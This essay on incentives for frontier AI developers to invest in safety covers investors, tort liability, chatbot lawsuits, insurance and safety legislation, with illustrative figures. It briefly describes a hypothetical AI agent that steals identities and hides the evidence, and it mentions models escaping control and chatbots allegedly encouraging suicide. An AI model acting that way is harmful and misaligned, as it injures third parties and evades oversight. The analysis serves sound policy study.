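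But the restrictions also protected people who were not party to the contract, such as Americans whom the government might put under surveillance. Their interests conflicted with the customer's, and only the customer had a contract to withdraw. The dispute concerned limits on use, and the department might well welcome spending on security or testing. Anthropic kept its restrictions and went on growing, but a developer that depended on military sales might have given in. Anthropic argues that the ruling puts other US companies at risk of punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

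### What investors reward

Investors can refuse to fund a company, vote against its managers or sell their shares. Selling can lower the share price, which matters to the people in charge because they usually own shares too. Amodei and his six co-founders hold about 10% of Anthropic, worth nearly $150bn at the price of its first public share offering, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Each 1% fall from that price would cost them about $1.5bn, so they have a strong reason to avoid doing what shareholders dislike.

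Share prices in September 2026 gave some evidence of how investors react to calls for slower AI development. On Saturday 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to increase models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. When markets closed on Monday, the chipmaker Nvidia was down 3.3%, its rival AMD 4% and the memory maker Micron about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). SoftBank, which has invested in OpenAI, fell as much as 13.2% during the day, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*.

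Some technology companies gained value instead. *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares rose almost 2% that morning and Microsoft's 1.6%. One analyst attributed the gains to such companies being able to stop building data centres and collect the returns from those they already had. Climbing oil prices and the yield on ten-year US government bonds, which had reached 5%, also contributed to some of the day's losses.

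The pattern suggests that investors were mainly estimating which companies would sell fewer chips. It is weak evidence about whether they would punish a developer for slowing down, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares at the time, and Amodei was proposing that the whole industry slow down together. Shareholders have more reason to object when a developer slows down alone, because it also loses customers to its rivals.

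Anthropic's share offering two months later was a more direct test. The company had told investors that its technology could pose existential risks to humanity. Risks took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which listed in June. One was a catastrophe whose damages might be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, an expert on share offerings said that long lists of risks are normal in such documents. These lists also help protect a company from investors who later claim that it misled them.

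Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic set the price at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November before the price slipped to about $99. The Korea Times reports that investors worried most about whether returns would justify the enormous spending on infrastructure. Buyers may have thought that Anthropic was safer than its rivals, or that the danger was small. Share prices are also a poor guide to the risk of extinction, because no investment would survive it. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. An investor who fears extinction therefore gains no financial protection from buying a safer company's shares.

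Anthropic has financial reasons to keep growing. It has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8bn due within 12 months. It made an operating loss of $567m in the third quarter. The Tech Portal also reports that it held $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, before the offering raised another $81.3bn. The company could probably afford to delay a model by some months, but a long pause that cut its revenue would make the later commitments hard to meet. The investors who bought another $26bn of shares privately included Nvidia, AMD and the chipmaker TSMC, which sell more when AI developers buy more computing power.

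Public shareholders have little formal control over how Anthropic responds to this pressure. The co-founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it has to weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this might make some investors value the shares less.

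On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems are safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Because of the voting structure, shareholders cannot force him to break that promise or to keep it. Based on the prospectus, thezvi concludes that Anthropic does not intend to slow down unless the rest of the industry does.

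Business Standard's *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026) reports that OpenAI confidentially filed for a share offering in June, but that in September Altman ruled one out for 2026, citing safety concerns. A company that stays private isn't valued daily by the stock market, but it also discloses less to outsiders. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, put its workforce at about 5,300 at the end of September, which lets outsiders work out that the roughly 150 engineers in its security drive were equal to nearly 3% of that number.

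### What buyers and investors can do

Business customers have the most influence before they sign a contract. They can ask for prompt notice of safety incidents, a warning before the provider removes a safeguard, and the right to leave without penalty after a serious accident. The contract should also specify who pays for which kinds of damage. Customers keep their bargaining power if they avoid long exclusive contracts and build software that can run on more than one company's model.

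A buyer can also test competing models before it looks at their prices. A bank might give each model the same simulated customer accounts, try to trick it into revealing private data or making an unauthorised payment, and reject any model that fails too often. The bank would need to repeat the tests after every major update. Such tests are better at catching ordinary errors than dangers that are rare or appear only outside tests.

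Small businesses can rarely afford such tests, but an industry association could run them once and share the results. It could also negotiate with the provider for its members and pay for safety training that benefits them all. This would address the problem of clients bargaining separately in Tsoy's model. Competition law may limit how far rival buyers can coordinate, so an association would need legal advice before negotiating prices.

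Investors can put questions to the company that its published safety policies may not answer:

- Who has the authority to delay a release, and when did that person last use it?
- Could the company meet its financial commitments if its next model came out six months late?
- Do executives earn more if a model comes out on time, and do they lose anything after a serious incident?
- What did the board change after the company's most recent incident?

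When founders control a company, other shareholders cannot outvote them, but a question at the annual meeting can still get a public answer. Large investors have more power while the company still needs their money, so they should raise safety concerns before they invest.

Funds that own shares in many companies have a particular reason to ask. If an AI system breaks into a bank, such a fund may lose money on its bank shares as well as on the developer's. Suppose that $2bn of the $7bn of harm that the imaginary company ignores falls on other listed companies. A fund that owned the same small percentage of every listed company would want the developer to count $5bn of harm instead of $3bn, and so to invest $161m in safety instead of $110m. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. But the same fund probably owns shares in chipmakers too, and September's share prices suggest that it would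 lose money on those if AI development slowed.

### Why harm to outsiders escapes

Some customers, such as fraudsters, want a product with fewer safeguards. Honest customers don't want to hurt anyone, but a business that buys a safer product pays all of the extra cost even when strangers get most of the benefit. Some businesses will pay it out of conscience or to protect their reputation. Others will choose a cheaper or more capable model, and better information about the risk to strangers may not change their minds.

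Shareholders, too, lose money from an accident only to the extent that the company has to pay for it or loses customers. In Tsoy's model, an injury to a stranger affects a client's decisions only if it raises the penalty b. If a court makes the travel agency compensate the stranger, the agency has a reason to demand a safer model from its provider.

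## Making companies pay for the harm they cause

People injured by an AI system can sue even if they are not the developer's customers or shareholders. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that tort law, which lets people claim compensation from whoever wrongfully injured them, already covers AI developers. A company owes reasonable care to everyone it foreseeably endangers. The prospect of damages adds to the company's financial risk, by an amount that depends on what victims have to prove, whom they can sue and how much the company can pay.

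### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence, a company pays only if it took less care than the law calls reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand gave the best-known definition of reasonable care in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Someone who leaves out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden (the cost) of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the loss it would cause. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P should be the amount by which the probability falls.

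Suppose damages are the only cost the imaginary company fears, and it has spent $110m on safety, leaving a risk of 3.3%. Spending another $69m would halve the risk and reduce expected harm by about $167m. A court applying Hand's test would therefore find the company negligent, as it would if the company had spent any amount below $230m.

Strict liability makes the company pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. If it has to pay for the whole $10bn accident, its costs are the same as society's, so it again spends $230m. In theory, then, the two standards produce the same amount of care. But a 1% risk remains, and that $100m of expected harm falls on the company under strict liability and on the victims under negligence.

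This difference affects how much risky activity takes place. Weil gives the example of a driver whose SUV hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, asking whether a company used well-established safety techniques but not whether it should have built such a system at all.

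Suppose the imaginary company's system would earn $280m before safety and accident costs, and would benefit nobody else. Even with the best precautions the system costs society $330m, so it should stay off the market. Under negligence the company would spend $230m on safety, owe no damages and release the system for a profit of $50m. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $50m and would not release it. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

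One advantage of negligence is that a company gains a lot by reaching the standard. If victims recover their losses only half the time, a strictly liable company expects to pay $5bn per accident instead of $10bn, so it invests $161m. Under negligence it would still invest $230m, because stopping at $161m would leave it with $100m in expected damages, for a total of $261m.

But this works only if the court knows that $230m is the right amount. Real courts rely on statutes, expert opinion and industry custom. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that many leading AI experts have close ties to the developers. If every developer spends $110m and courts accept that as reasonable, the imaginary company has no reason to spend more.

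Negligence liability can also discourage a company from investigating a danger, or from writing down what it finds, because the record could help a plaintiff later. However, National Law Review's *Florida Just Pulled the Pin on AI Liability* (2026) advises developers to keep thorough records of safety reviews as their first line of defence. Whether a company does so probably depends on what it expects to find. Strict liability largely removes the problem because the victim does not have to show what the company knew. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest that a legislature could also require companies to investigate and document the risks.

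American courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. They consider how large the risk is, whether reasonable care could reduce it, how common the activity is and how useful it is to society. Training a frontier model might qualify, but courts rarely add new activities to this category, and they usually decline to apply the doctrine to a product that has left its maker's control. Law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers under current law if they see AI as socially useful, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*.

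Product liability law, which covers people hurt by defective products, is a more likely route to something close to strict liability. The rules vary by state, and many resemble negligence even though lawyers often call them strict. A judge may ask, for example, whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design. The rules apply only to products, and as of 2024, courts that had considered software mostly did not count it as a product unless it was part of a physical object.

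### Proving the cause and deciding who pays

A plaintiff also has to connect the injury to something the developer did. Van der Merwe and colleagues imagine a criminal who uses AI to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Cases like this are one reason the imaginary company might pay only half the time.

Plaintiffs do not always need to know what went on inside the model. Anat Lior, a law professor whom Axios interviewed, compares the problem to a self-driving car that runs a red light. A court can reasonably infer from the circumstances that something was wrong with the car, without examining its data.

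Fault is harder to prove when an AI system does something wrong that nobody asked for. In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf) to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The user was not careless. To show that the developer was, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that it should have taken and that would have prevented the theft, and there may not be one.

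Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close this gap. The developer would have to pay victims who proved that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a person had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some torts depend on intention, which an AI system may not have, so courts would presume whatever state of mind they would infer from the same conduct in a human, and the developer could try to rebut that presumption.

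When someone deliberately misuses an AI system to commit a crime, the developer can usually escape liability if the crime was unforeseeable. Developers have publicly warned about many kinds of misuse, which makes it harder for them to claim that they could not have foreseen it. But states have disagreed for years about when a gun manufacturer should pay for a shooting, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect similar disagreement over AI.

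*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (Wentworth, 2023) argues that manufacturers should usually pay for misuse, because some of a product's millions of users will always be careless or malicious and only a change in the design can reduce the total harm. One commenter replied that deliberate misuse is different from carelessness, because a malicious user can adapt to a safeguard after the designer has finished, and could prevent the harm simply by not causing it. Another suggested holding manufacturers to a list of reasonable precautions, which is close to a negligence standard.

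The commenters' objection is strong for a backpack manufacturer, which can't stop a thief from using its backpacks. It is weaker for a developer that runs a model on its own servers, because the developer can watch for misuse, block accounts and update its safeguards. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of that control, so the question becomes whether it should have published them.

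Several companies may have contributed to the same accident, for example if one trained the model, another adapted it, and a third sold it to the public. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued both a chatbot's maker and Google over her teenager's suicide. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* explains that the court let her proceed with the claim that Google was liable as the manufacturer of a component. According to the complaint, Google contributed AI technology, provided access to essential infrastructure, and helped integrate its models into the app.

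Economists' rough rule for such cases is to charge whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The law's choice matters because, although companies can shift the cost by contract, bargaining is expensive and some parties have little power. A large developer could insist that a small client cover all claims, and the client might then be unable to pay the victims. Letting victims sue the developer directly avoids this problem.

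### When the damages exceed the company's assets

A company that cannot pay the full damages for a harm is judgment-proof, and liability beyond its assets does not deter it. The economist Steven Shavell listed this among the reasons for using regulation as well as liability. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) puts the damage from Hurricane Katrina at about $125bn and cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16tn. No AI developer could pay for harm on the scale of the pandemic. Anthropic could perhaps pay for harm on the scale of Katrina, since it held roughly $213bn in cash and short-term investments after its share offering (its September balance plus the proceeds), but it has promised much of that money to suppliers.

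The table shows what the imaginary company would invest if it were strictly liable and had no other reason to be careful.

| Situation | Expected payment per accident | Safety investment | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm | $10bn | $230m | 1% |
| Victims recover half the time | $5bn | $161m | 2% |
| It has only $4bn in assets | $4bn | $139m | 2.5% |
| Victims recover half the time and it has $4bn | $2bn | $69m | 5% |
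| Victims recover half the time, damages are double and it can pay $20bn | $10bn | $230m | 1% |
| Victims recover half the time, damages are double but it can pay only $10bn | $5bn | $161m | 2% |

(Illustration, not an estimate.)

Doubling the damages makes up for the victims who never recover anything, but only if the company can pay $20bn. If it has only $10bn, the larger award doesn't increase what it pays.

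Punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation, could work better if courts imposed them after smaller accidents, as Weil has proposed. Some small accidents have the same causes as a catastrophe that no company could pay for. After such an accident, the court would charge the company for the larger risk it had been taking, while courts still function and the company can still pay.

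Suppose the imaginary company has $4bn, so $6bn of the harm from a $10bn accident would go unpaid. The same faults can also cause a $50m accident, which is always five times as likely. The court could divide the missing $6bn by five and add $1.2bn to the damages for the smaller accident. The company can afford that, and its safety investment returns to about $230m. But if the court thought the smaller accident was 50 times as likely, it would add only $120m, and the company would invest about $158m. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

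Nobody knows the real ratio, which is the main difficulty. American law is another obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing them on injuries that never happened. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that few awards far above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio in the example is 24 to one. Legislation could remove the first two legal obstacles, but not the constitutional limit.

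Wentworth objects to punitive damages because they can work like a ban. Ordinary liability lets a company sell a product that does more good than harm, as long as it pays for the harm. A large enough penalty stops the sale of even such a product. In principle, Weil's damages avoid this problem because they would equal the expected harm that the company otherwise wouldn't pay for. But a jury that greatly overestimated the risk would still impose something close to a ban.

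Compulsory insurance can work without a warning accident. If the imaginary company has to buy $10bn of cover, and the insurer can see how careful it is, the premium falls by a dollar for every dollar of expected harm that safety spending prevents. The company would then invest $230m in safety even if it had few assets of its own. An insurer may also judge the risk more soberly than the company's managers do. This matters because liability alone tends to favour optimists, so the companies that deploy most eagerly may be those that most overrate the safety of their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues compare this danger to the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest bidder in an auction to have overestimated the value of the prize.

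But if the insurer charges the same premium whatever the company does, insurance removes the incentive it was meant to create. The company would owe nothing extra after an accident, so without other pressure it would spend nothing on safety. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some researchers doubt how well insurers monitor their customers. Insurers also have little data on AI accidents. They usually insist on a limit to what they'll pay, so one option is to require cover only up to an amount they can bear. The United States has combined compulsory insurance with special liability rules for nuclear power since 1957, though reactors have changed far less from year to year than AI models have.

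Friedman would instead make frontier developers liable for one another. If one of them caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all the damage, the others would have to pay the rest, in proportion to how risky each was. He compares this to American insurance guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the obligations of a failed competitor.

If the imaginary company has $4bn, it invests $139m. Raising that to $230m would cost another $92m and save the company only $60m in expected damages, so it would not do so alone. But if its rivals owed the other $6bn, the same increase would save them $90m. They would gain by paying the missing $32m themselves, or by threatening to stop sharing research until the company spent more. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

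The obvious objection is moral hazard, since a company may take more risks when others share the cost. Friedman replies that rivals need not pay until the company at fault has exhausted its own assets, so it would lose no less than it does today. The public already pays for whatever a bankrupt company cannot, and rivals are better placed than the public to notice danger and have a reason to act on it.

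His formula for dividing the cost is less convincing. It might use computing power, the size of the models and revenue from AI, but these measure a company's size more than its caution, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one. Rivals would also need inside information to monitor one another properly, and their combined assets would not cover a $16tn disaster.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

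American courts have begun to face some of these questions in cases about chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that year after becoming deeply attached to its chatbots. The company argued that strict product liability did not apply because the chatbot was software, not a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida rejected that argument and let the main claims go ahead, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes.

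The case ended before a jury could hear it. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that a court filing of 7 January 2026 disclosed a settlement with Character.AI, its two founders and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available, so outsiders could not tell how much the companies paid. A settlement compensates the family but leaves other developers without a judgment to learn from. Van der Merwe and colleagues consider this a general weakness of tort law, since most viable claims end in settlement.

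Character.AI did change its product, announcing in the autumn of 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots. The announcement came roughly a year after Garcia sued and several months after the Florida ruling, but before the settlement. The timing suggests that the lawsuits contributed. But public criticism of companion chatbots was also growing, and the company referred only to questions people had raised about how teenagers should use the technology.

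OpenAI faces many more claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege that ChatGPT contributed to his death. A California court is now handling *Raine v. OpenAI* together with 11 other cases, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Four of those 11 rely partly on negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can itself establish negligence. Those plaintiffs cite California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide.

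A later case comes close to Hand's comparison of costs and benefits. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, and her parents allege that ChatGPT gave her a plan to stop taking her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they argue that OpenAI already knew how to build the missing safeguard. Its published rules for its models treated copyright as a limit that users could not override, while the rule on medical advice was weaker. The claims are unproven. OpenAI withdrew the model involved, GPT-4o, from its consumer app the day after Wan died, but the article does not connect the withdrawal to a lawsuit.

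State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida did so in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. The October suits mainly accuse the company of claiming its products were safe when they were not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). As evidence, the states cite OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. Breaking a voluntary promise can therefore become expensive, though companies may respond by promising less. The states also cite the attack on Hugging Face, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

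Oregon followed on 17 November, suing OpenAI for at least $2.035bn, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026). The state based the figure on how many Oregon children use ChatGPT or have access to it. The complaint also cites an outside group's tests of OpenAI's new version for teenagers. The testers used more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, and the chatbot offered no source of help a quarter of the time. If the tests are right, the new version still had serious faults more than a year after the first suits.

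OpenAI disputes the basic legal theory. It asked a federal court to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for a user's crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and Mathur-Ashton reported in November that OpenAI had again asked for dismissal (2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*).

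Plaintiffs have got further against social media companies. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed a young user, and awarded millions of dollars. A judge upheld the verdict in June. The companies had argued that the claim was barred by free speech and by Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what users post. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge distinguished harmful content from harmful design, and held that the companies could be liable for the design. Meta said it expected an appeal court to overturn the ruling. If the ruling survives, people suing AI developers will have a model to follow.

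All these cases concern harm to identifiable people. Tort law is much less suited to harms spread across many people, such as election interference, because no single victim loses enough to make suing worthwhile.

### New laws and insurance policies

Legislatures can settle some of these questions without waiting for the courts. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. According to Axios, a separate Senate bill would require online platforms to use reasonable care when they design features that keep minors engaged, but the House passed a child safety bill without such a duty.

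Companies may ask for protection from lawsuits in return for following safety rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that such a shield would remove the incentive to do more than the rules require, which could freeze safety practice at an early stage. Courts already treat compliance as evidence, but not conclusive proof, of reasonable care, so a careful company gets some protection without a shield.

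The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Manufacturers must pay for harm caused by a defect even if they were not careless. Victims must still prove the defect and that it caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity.

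If such rules raised the share of victims who win compensation from half to three quarters, the imaginary company would invest $201m instead of $161m. These figures are illustrative, not estimates. But the directive covers only certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and the loss of property or data. Someone who merely lost money through a chatbot's bad tax advice could not claim under it. The directive also exempts free, open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity.

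Insurers have started to separate AI from other risks. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions that let insurers refuse to pay for harm from generative AI under a company's general liability policy. Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses when a chatbot performs worse than expected.

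A business that loses its general insurance cover has a reason to buy a specialist policy, and a specialist insurer can ask for tests before agreeing to insure the business. This could put some pressure on the model's developer. But these policies mostly cover businesses that use AI, and routine errors are far easier to insure than the kind of catastrophe that Anthropic warned its investors about.

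### Whether liability makes products safer

Strict liability can stop companies from selling useful products. The imaginary company's system earned $280m, and keeping it off the market was right because it benefited nobody else and cost society $330m. But suppose it also brought $200m of benefits to people who did not pay for them, such as patients who gained from a medical discovery. The system would then be worth $480m in total and society would want it. A company liable for all the harm would still expect to lose $50m and would withhold it. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

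Van der Merwe and colleagues take this objection seriously but think it applies more to strict liability than to negligence. Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will have ample reason to build it even if they must pay for the harm it causes. This reply is persuasive for products whose value customers pay for, but less so for open research or free tools. Subsidizing those would be better than exempting their developers from liability.

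No study has yet measured whether liability makes AI developers more careful, but economists have studied its effect on doctors. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared patients in the US military's health system. Soldiers on active duty could not sue over negligent care at a military hospital, but their family members could, and everyone could sue a civilian hospital. When military hospitals closed, many patients had to move to civilian ones, which made it possible to separate the effect of liability from other differences between hospitals and patients. The study found suggestive evidence that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on inpatient care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients.

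So doctors who could be sued provided more treatment, but it brought no measurable benefit. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found signs that liability does have a benefit. After five states capped some malpractice damages between 2003 and 2006, patient safety gradually worsened there compared with states that did not. The results don't necessarily conflict, since one study looked at military patients and the other at adverse events across whole states. Together they suggest that liability changes behaviour, but that some of the change may be wasted.

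Wentworth attributes the waste to the fact that doctors can defend themselves in court by ordering tests, whether or not the tests help the patient, while simple measures such as washing hands may go neglected. He would make hospitals liable for all harm patients suffer in their care, so that only real improvements saved them money. His example is workers' compensation, which made American employers pay a fixed amount for almost any injury at work, regardless of fault. Employers then added safety devices to machines, and accident rates fell, though other changes in industry may have contributed.

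Some doctors have responded to lawsuits defensively, and AI developers could do the same by giving users more warnings and keeping longer records of tests that never change a release. A court would reward this if it asked only whether the company followed the usual procedures. To reward safety, it would have to ask whether the tests found the fault that caused the injury, and what the company did about it.

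## Writing and enforcing safety rules

A court can examine how a company handled a fault only after the fault has hurt someone. Safety rules apply earlier, and they can restrain a company that would lose little from an accident. A rule could make the imaginary company spend the adequate $230m instead of $110m, even though its exposure stayed at $3bn. But it is hard to write a rule that improves safety when nobody can measure the risk well, and hard to ensure that breaking the rule costs a company more than it saves.

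### Who has to follow the rules

Legislators usually want to regulate only the few companies whose models could cause a disaster. They cannot measure danger directly, so they use computing power and revenue as proxies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to developers that also had revenue above $500m in the previous year (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

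These thresholds are easy to check but crude. A start-up that has raised billions but sold nothing escapes the heavier duties, no matter how dangerous its model is. A fixed computing threshold also becomes less reliable over time, because developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power.

Letting an agency adjust the threshold would help. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would set the initial threshold at 10²⁵ calculations and have the head of a new department revise it every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. California's legislators, by contrast, removed the attorney general's power to adjust SB 53's definitions, so a state department can only recommend changes.

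A law also has to specify which harms count. SB 53 covers "catastrophic" risks, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1bn of property. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The law therefore does not cover the chatbot cases now before the courts. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, so it is not clear that the law would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face.

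### What a rule can demand

SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer has to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and a report with each new model. The law does not say how good the framework has to be. Disclosure suits legislators who don't know what safe development looks like, and it gives customers, journalists and plaintiffs published commitments to hold the company to. But the company chooses what to measure and reports its own results. It can also redact trade secrets and security details, as long as it keeps the unredacted version for five years.

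The law also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, which makes a voluntary policy enforceable. Companies may respond by promising less, as they may in response to lawsuits over broken pledges. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Rules about process or spending can lead to box-ticking, in which employees complete every required step and the danger stays much the same. If the imaginary company met a $230m spending rule by putting $60m of it into useless paperwork, the remaining risk would be 1.8% instead of 1%. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

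A rule that limits the risk itself gives no credit for paperwork, and it leaves the company free to find the cheapest method. It may also age better. Suppose that new techniques halved the cost of safety, so that $50m instead of $100m cut the imaginary company's risk by 63%. The adequate level would then be $150m, with a remaining risk of 0.5%. An old rule that still demanded $230m would cost society about $40m more than the ideal, counting both safety spending and expected harm. An old rule that demanded a risk of 1% would cost only about $15m more than the ideal. (Illustration, not an estimate.)

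But somebody has to measure the 1%, and no one can yet do so reliably for a frontier model. The best available substitute may be a list of specific tests that a model must pass, which brings back the danger that companies will prepare for the tests and neglect everything else.

Senators considered a looser standard in September 2026. Their draft would have created a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that a company was taking reasonable steps and sent government auditors to test its products. In a second report, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Reuters said it could not establish what would count as "reasonable". A vague standard can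 still apply as techniques change, but companies can't be sure in advance what it requires.

The strictest option is to require a company to get a licence before it trains or releases a model. The company then has to show that its model is safe enough, whereas under most other rules the government has to show that something is wrong before it can act. This is a strong argument for licensing when an accident could be irreversible.

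A licensing agency needs people who can judge a new model within weeks. Its officials also learn about wrongful rejections sooner than wrongful approvals, because a company complains at once when they reject its safe model, while a dangerous model they approve may look fine for years. They may also become too cautious after a scandal. In the United States, an executive order rules out mandatory licensing before release.

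Letting the government suspend particular models is a compromise between these approaches. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The Senate draft would have let companies challenge such decisions in federal court. Developers could release most models without delay, but the government would have to identify dangerous ones in time to suspend them.

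### Who checks

A government agency can demand documents that a company would never show its rivals, and it can update detailed rules without a new law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the broad powers New York has given its Department of Financial Services to write and enforce rules for AI developers. The department will have to compete with those developers for the technical staff it needs.

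Agencies can also start to serve the companies they supervise, a problem known as capture. A recent dispute over the US Commerce Department, which controls exports of AI chips, shows why people worry about this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the department's agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and these events do not prove improper influence. Still, both the FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft would put this department in charge of supervising AI developers.

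Independent auditors could help enforce safety rules. Nat Purser, whose organisation wants audits for all frontier developers, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee. An early version of SB 53 required audits from 2030, which would have given a young industry time to grow, but legislators dropped the requirement in response to opposition. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028.

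An auditor that depends on the developer for its income has a reason to be lenient. The agency could choose the auditor and bill the company, and a second auditor could recheck a sample of the results. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, is more modest. It would require AI auditors to register with the state and would give the public a way to report misconduct.

Another California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have the state license private organisations to set standards and certify developers. Several verifiers could try different methods and revise their standards faster than a legislature could. But they would also compete for customers, and the easiest way to attract developers might be to demand less of them. The arrangement works only if the state tests the verifiers' judgement and withdraws licences from those that certify dangerous models. As introduced, the bill also offered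 certified developers some protection in court, which would weaken liability in cases where the verifier had missed a problem.

### What a breach has to cost

Suppose the law requires the imaginary company to spend $230m. If it obeys, it also expects to lose $30m from an accident (1% of its $3bn exposure), so its total cost is $260m. If it keeps spending $110m, it expects to lose $100m, for a total of $210m. Breaking the rule therefore saves it $50m. If the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering the breach, a fine F deters the company only if

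0.20 × F > $50m, that is, F > $250m.

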